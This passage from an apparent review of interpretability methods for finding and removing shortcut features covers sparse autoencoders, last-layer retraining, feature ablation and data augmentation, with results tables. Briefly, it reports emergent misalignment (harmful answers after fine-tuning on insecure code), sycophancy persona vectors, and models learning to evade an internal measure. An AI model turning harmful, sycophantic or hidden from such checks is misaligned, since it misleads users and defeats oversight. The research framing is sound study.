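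Sparse autoencoders could help identify possible shortcut features from inside the model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats an autoencoder's dictionary entries as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. But researchers often use the entries to examine something they already suspect. For example, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies a vision-language model that raised false alarms about workers being struck by machinery, and ranks dictionary entries by how well each detects workers, excavators and the relation between them. This ranking can show where the model represents a known concept, but it would not reveal a cue that nobody had thought to label.

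Testing a model on altered data also requires researchers to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand, but it gives clear results. Park and colleagues laid patterns over photographs and trained classifiers on images in which the pattern always matched the object. The classifiers scored 100% on similar images but 36% when the researchers removed the pattern. When the pattern belonged to another class, the classifiers chose that class 86% of the time. The researchers didn't need to inspect the model because they had added the pattern themselves.

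### Misleading labels and unfamiliar features

People reviewing features decide what to flag from the label or picture, and labels are least reliable where shortcuts are most likely. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that, in toy models, a sparse autoencoder can mix part of one feature into the entry for another if the two tend to occur together. A shortcut feature occurs together with the core feature by definition, at least in the training data. An entry labelled "cow" might therefore also contain some of the direction for grass, and a reviewer would approve it.

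Reviewers can wrongly accept or wrongly reject an unfamiliar feature, such as the faint grain in the earlier example of lung scans. Singla and Feizi's workers judged features by location, and the grain lies on the lung, so they would probably have classed it as part of the main object even if it came from the scanner. A reviewer who rejected every feature she couldn't name would discard the grain even if it were an early sign of disease. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

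One reply is that inspection only has to suggest possible shortcuts, because behavioural tests can confirm them. This worked for the source tag, the blue padding and the bird feeders. The approach handles false alarms well but misses shortcuts that nobody flagged. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, 20 of which are shortcuts, and a reviewer flags 50 features, including 12 of the shortcuts. Testing clears the other 38 flagged features, but the remaining 8 shortcuts never get tested.

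Researchers could test every feature, whatever it seems to represent, by checking whether it still predicts the correct label when conditions change. A feature that predicts pneumonia at one hospital but not at another deserves a closer look, even if nobody can say what it responds to. This approach needs data from the second hospital, and with those data a simple accuracy test would already reveal a serious failure. To repair the model, researchers would also need to know which features are responsible, and looking inside the model could help identify them.

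## Changing a model by way of its features

Finding a network's grass feature does not by itself make the network recognise a cow on a beach. The argument that knowledge of learned features can guide improvement needs four premises:

1. Engineers can identify the features that the network uses.
2. They can tell the bad ones from the good ones.
3. Changing the bad ones changes the network's behaviour as intended.
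4. No equally serious fault takes their place.

An engineer who wants a network to stop identifying cows by grass might edit a grass feature that has no influence on the answer, or remove a useful hoof feature because someone labelled it "ground". Her edit might also damage other features. Even if it works, the network might start to identify cows by fences instead. Published attempts to improve models this way differ in which of these problems they avoid.

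### Repairing the first layers

Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures of features to improve AlexNet. They noticed that its first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between, and that some looked "dead". The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too sparsely. AlexNet applied its first-layer filters only at every fourth pixel. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every 20. Sampling at every second pixel distinguishes them.

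Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the spacing, or stride, from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinct and the aliasing disappeared. They report that the correct class was missing from the modified network's top five answers for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet.

The repair may not explain the whole improvement, because the new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5. Widening those layers, a change not based on the pictures, lowered the error further, to 16.0%. Still, the pictures revealed a fault, and the network redesigned without it had a lower error.

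The repair succeeded without anyone needing to know what the features meant, since an engineer can recognise aliasing without knowing whether a filter helps to detect dogs or cars. It also did not specifically address shortcuts. The feature map that responded to grass was in the redesigned network, and that network's lower error on ordinary test images doesn't show whether it relied on grass more or less than AlexNet had.

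### Retraining only the last layer

Zeiler and Fergus also reused the features their network had learned from ImageNet for a different task, classifying the photographs in Caltech-256 into 256 classes. They kept the trained layers fixed and trained a new final classifier. With 60 training photographs per class, it reached 74.2% accuracy, while a network trained from scratch on the same photographs reached 38.8%.

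In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made networks rely less on shortcuts by retraining only the last layer. They trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

Suppose the last layer of a bird classifier computes the score 3b + 2c, where a positive score means "waterbird". The background feature b is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the bird feature c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. A waterbird on land scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. A new last layer trained on balanced data might learn 0b + 2c, because b doesn't help predict the bird there. The same photograph then scores 2, although neither feature has changed.

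Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training photographs show a bird on the wrong background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The shortcut is negation in MNLI and the mention of a demographic group in CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining. The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut on which the network is least accurate, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data.

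| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the core features were already present and that the original last layer gave them too little weight. A further test supports this. When they tested the Waterbirds network on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on such pictures. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on the grey pictures, but only 38.4% in the worst group when backgrounds were present.

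The change lowered accuracy by up to five points on data like the training data, where the shortcut is useful. An engineer who expects conditions to stay the same might reasonably decide not to make it.

#### When the core features are missing

The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may have had good bird features before any training on Waterbirds. To find out whether networks learn core features without this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained new networks on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a linear probe could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched and the harder image was a car or a truck, the probe did much worse. Shah and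 colleagues' networks may have represented some information about the vehicles that never affected their answers.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a case in which retraining only a network's last layer did little to correct its reliance on shortcuts. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on similar pictures and 0% in the worst group. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the shortcuts randomised raised the worst-group score to only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on birds, the scores were much closer, at 95.7% for last-layer retraining and 98.2% for full retraining.

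A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so its success depends on what earlier training produced. The method also needs very little interpretation, because researchers only have to know the shortcut well enough to collect balanced data and don't have to find or name the background feature in the network. The results therefore support the premise that changing how a model uses its features changes its behaviour, but they leave open whether people can identify those features.

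### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Sometimes balanced data do not exist. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created such a case with short biographies. The task was to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels fit gender as well as they fit profession.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activity of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used sparse autoencoders to break that activity into dictionary entries. They then estimated how much each entry a mattered:

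effect = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here m(x) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If setting an entry to zero lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is about 0.41. Testing thousands of entries one by one would be slow, so the researchers approximated the effects using gradients. They found 67 entries with substantial effects.

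For each of these, Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated it most and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67, including entries that promoted words associated with women, to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50% in the second column.

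| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 entries removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 entries removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 single units removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This is good evidence for all four premises in one small case. The retraining is especially informative because it used the same biased biographies. The classifier could have learned to recognise gender again through the remaining features, but its reliance on gender did not return.

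The dictionary was also necessary, because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the single units and so had no basis for choosing which to remove. The table's row for single units shows the result when they used the balanced data to choose instead. With the dictionary, choosing entries by hand worked at least as well as using the balanced data. When the researchers removed the 55 entries that most affected gender predictions on that data, overall accuracy was the same as with the hand-chosen entries, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%.

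This case is easy, however, because everybody knows that gender is not a profession, and features for gender are easy to recognise in text. The measured effects could not separate gender features from profession features, since both predicted the training labels perfectly, so the repair depended on someone reading the feature labels and knowing which features belonged to the task. The procedure would not work for an unfamiliar feature such as the faint grain in the lung scans. The autoencoders also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a shortcut in that missing part would not appear in any list of features.

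### Changing directions during training

Researchers can also intervene while a model is learning. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, choose directions that represent unwanted concepts and erase them throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, they replace the activity h with

h − (h · v)v

This leaves no activity along v, so training cannot reduce the error by using that direction. One test case was emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Erasing the chosen directions reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data, and the model still performed well on the narrow task.

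*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study with Anthropic, does nearly the reverse. To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, the researchers average the model's activity over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that do not. They then add this direction to the model's activity while fine-tuning it on data that would encourage the trait. Suppose the model would fit the data best with an activity of 4 along the direction, but it produces 0. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model produces 4. If the researchers add the 4 themselves, the weights need to change little, and the trait largely disappears when the researchers stop adding it. Suppressing the trait after training also worked, but tended to do more damage to the model's general abilities.

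In the persona study, the researchers decided in advance which traits to control. The study's success is therefore evidence that directions can control behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether they can help find unexpected faults. In the study of erased directions, someone still had to inspect candidate directions and decide which were unwanted.

#### A penalty on texture

An experiment with image networks shows more precisely what can replace an unwanted feature. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce texture bias in a ResNet-50 trained on ten ImageNet classes. During training, they blurred some images, added speckle noise or changed the colours in others, and left the rest alone. They trained a second classifier to identify from the network's features which change, if any, had been made to each image. They reversed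 the gradient from this classifier so that training pushed the network to discard the information the classifier needed.

On images with conflicting shape and texture, the standard network chose the shape's class 19.1% of the time and the texture's class 55.1% of the time. With the penalty, the network chose the texture's class only 48.2% of the time, but it still chose the shape's class 19.1% of the time, so more of its answers matched neither cue. The shape bias formula would show an improvement, from about 26% to 28%, although the network was no better at recognising shapes.

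The full method added a layer that compares parts of an image with learned examples. It raised choices of shape to 29.8% and lowered choices of texture to 29.7%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.9 points. Answers that matched neither shape nor texture rose from about 26% to 40%. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues credit the combination of the layer and the penalty, but their version without the penalty had not gone through the main stage of training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra training.

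The penalty also acts on a proxy for texture, the information that distinguishes blurred, noisy and recoloured images from clean ones. Some of that information may help the model recognise shape, since blur affects outlines as well as surfaces. Training a model against an internal measure can also make the measure uninformative, because the model may learn to do the same thing in a form the measure does not detect.

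### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If dictionary entries are the right parts to edit, they should also be useful for detection. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes trained directly on the model's activity performed very well. Classifiers built from a few dictionary entries did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

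The result is evidence against the idea that a dictionary finds the features a task needs. It is consistent with the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found in what dictionary entries detect. It also means that anyone who proposes to use a dictionary has to justify choosing it over a probe, which takes far less compute to train.

But the comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers had labels for what they wanted to detect. Marks and colleagues' original classifier was also a linear classifier trained on a model's activity, and it scored 24.4% in its worst group because the labels fitted both gender and profession. Editing dictionary entries helped because it let the researchers use knowledge that the labels lacked and that more biographies of the same kind would not have supplied. A probe is likely to be better when the training labels single out the right concept, while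 a dictionary has an advantage when they do not and a person can recognise what is wrong.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Most tests of shortcut removal use data with a single planted shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real images contain several, and argue that reducing a network's reliance on one often increases its reliance on others. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which both the background and a second object beside the car match the type of car 95% of the time.

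Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. For a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which discourage the use of texture, accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points.

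The carton figures are only thin evidence that one shortcut replaced another. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is about six photographs. By other measures in the same study, the network trained on stylized images relied on the watermark less. The watermark lowered its overall accuracy by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, and raised the average probability it gave to "carton" by 4.9 points instead of 7.6.

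#### How the loss of one shortcut can cause new errors

Alavi offers an explanation for such effects and tests it. In his simplified model, the core feature and each shortcut add to or subtract from a score, and the answer is correct if the total is positive:

margin = core + shortcuts that point to the right class − shortcuts that point to the wrong class

Training a network to ignore one shortcut can cause errors on images where another shortcut is misleading. Suppose the bird's shape contributes 2 to the margin, the background 3 and a watermark 2. For a photograph in which only the background is misleading, the margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the network is right. If an engineer trains the network to ignore the watermark, the watermark drops out of the sum and no longer offsets part of the background's influence. The margin becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the network is wrong.

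The margin improves from −3 to −1 for a photograph in which both shortcuts mislead. Alavi proves that in his model, worst-group accuracy never falls as the network learns to ignore more shortcuts, though accuracy can fall for particular groups.

He reproduced this with bird photographs in which the background matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. He trained networks on edited copies with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

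| Shortcut randomised in training | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

The effect can be much larger. In an artificial task with eight shortcuts, training a network to ignore four of them lowered its accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading.

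In the bird example, the network relies on the background exactly as much after the repair as before. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support, so a rise in errors from one shortcut does not prove that the network has come to rely on it more. Li and colleagues measure shortcuts mainly by such errors, so part of what they describe may be lost support. The distinction matters more to an engineer deciding what to fix next than to a user, who gets the wrong answer either way. Alavi's proofs cover only simple linear models, but in his deep networks, 97.6% of the significant changes in accuracy went in the direction he had predicted. He discloses that AI tools helped produce both the proofs and the experiments.

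These results weaken but don't refute the premise that fixing one fault doesn't create another equally serious one. Fixing one shortcut usually helped the worst group, but testing for that shortcut alone would have missed the new errors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly criticizes the field for evaluations that mostly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts.

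A repaired network can also return to its old shortcut. When Park and colleagues retrained repaired networks on biased data, the networks had largely returned to the shortcut after one pass through the data. After 48 passes, they chose the class associated with the pattern for every conflicting image. A developer who fine-tunes a repaired model on new data therefore has to check for the shortcut again.

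### Comparison with better data and augmentation

Instead of editing features, researchers can change the data from which the network learns them. Kirichenko and colleagues report a simple version for Waterbirds, which discards photographs until all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The rarest combination has 56 photographs, so only 224 of the 4,795 remain. A pretrained network trained on such a subset reached 89.1% accuracy in its worst group, compared with 92.9% for retraining the last layer. On CelebA, the figures were 85.6% and 88.3%.

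Altering the images can work even better if the alterations are exact. Alavi compared several methods under the same training settings. The table shows their worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Last layer retrained using group labels | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| Whole network retrained, exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | – |
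| Retrained with edits made by generative models | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

Exact edits were possible for Waterbirds and UrbanCars because researchers had assembled the images from separate pieces. For ordinary photographs, a generative model has to make the edits, and the last row shows how much worse they work. They rarely damaged the object, but many failed to change the background. On CelebA, where the edits had to change only a person's apparent gender, they did not help.

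Faulty edits to training data can also make a model worse. Alavi replaced the bird in some edited photographs with one from the other class and kept the old label. When the training edits changed only the background, a 5% share of these faulty images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Someone who edits data therefore has to tell good changes from bad ones, as someone who edits features does, but this is easier with data because a person can see that a photograph shows the wrong bird.

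Data augmentation was already a strong alternative when Zeiler and Fergus redesigned AlexNet. Their best combination of networks had a test error of 14.8%, and they cite work by Howard that reached 13.5%, mainly through augmentation. They note that the two approaches could easily be combined.

Knowing which features a model uses may be unnecessary when training examples are easy to rewrite. Alavi trained language classifiers on MNLI and tested them on HANS, the dataset of misleading sentence pairs. Classifiers trained the ordinary way scored 59.0%. Choosing which kinds of rewriting to train on by examining the model's mistakes raised the score to 62.8%, and choosing them by how strongly they affected the model's output raised it to 62.4%. Training on all twelve kinds gave 64.7%. With the biographies, by contrast, the researchers had no balanced examples to train on, and they could use what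 they knew about the task only by changing the model's features directly.
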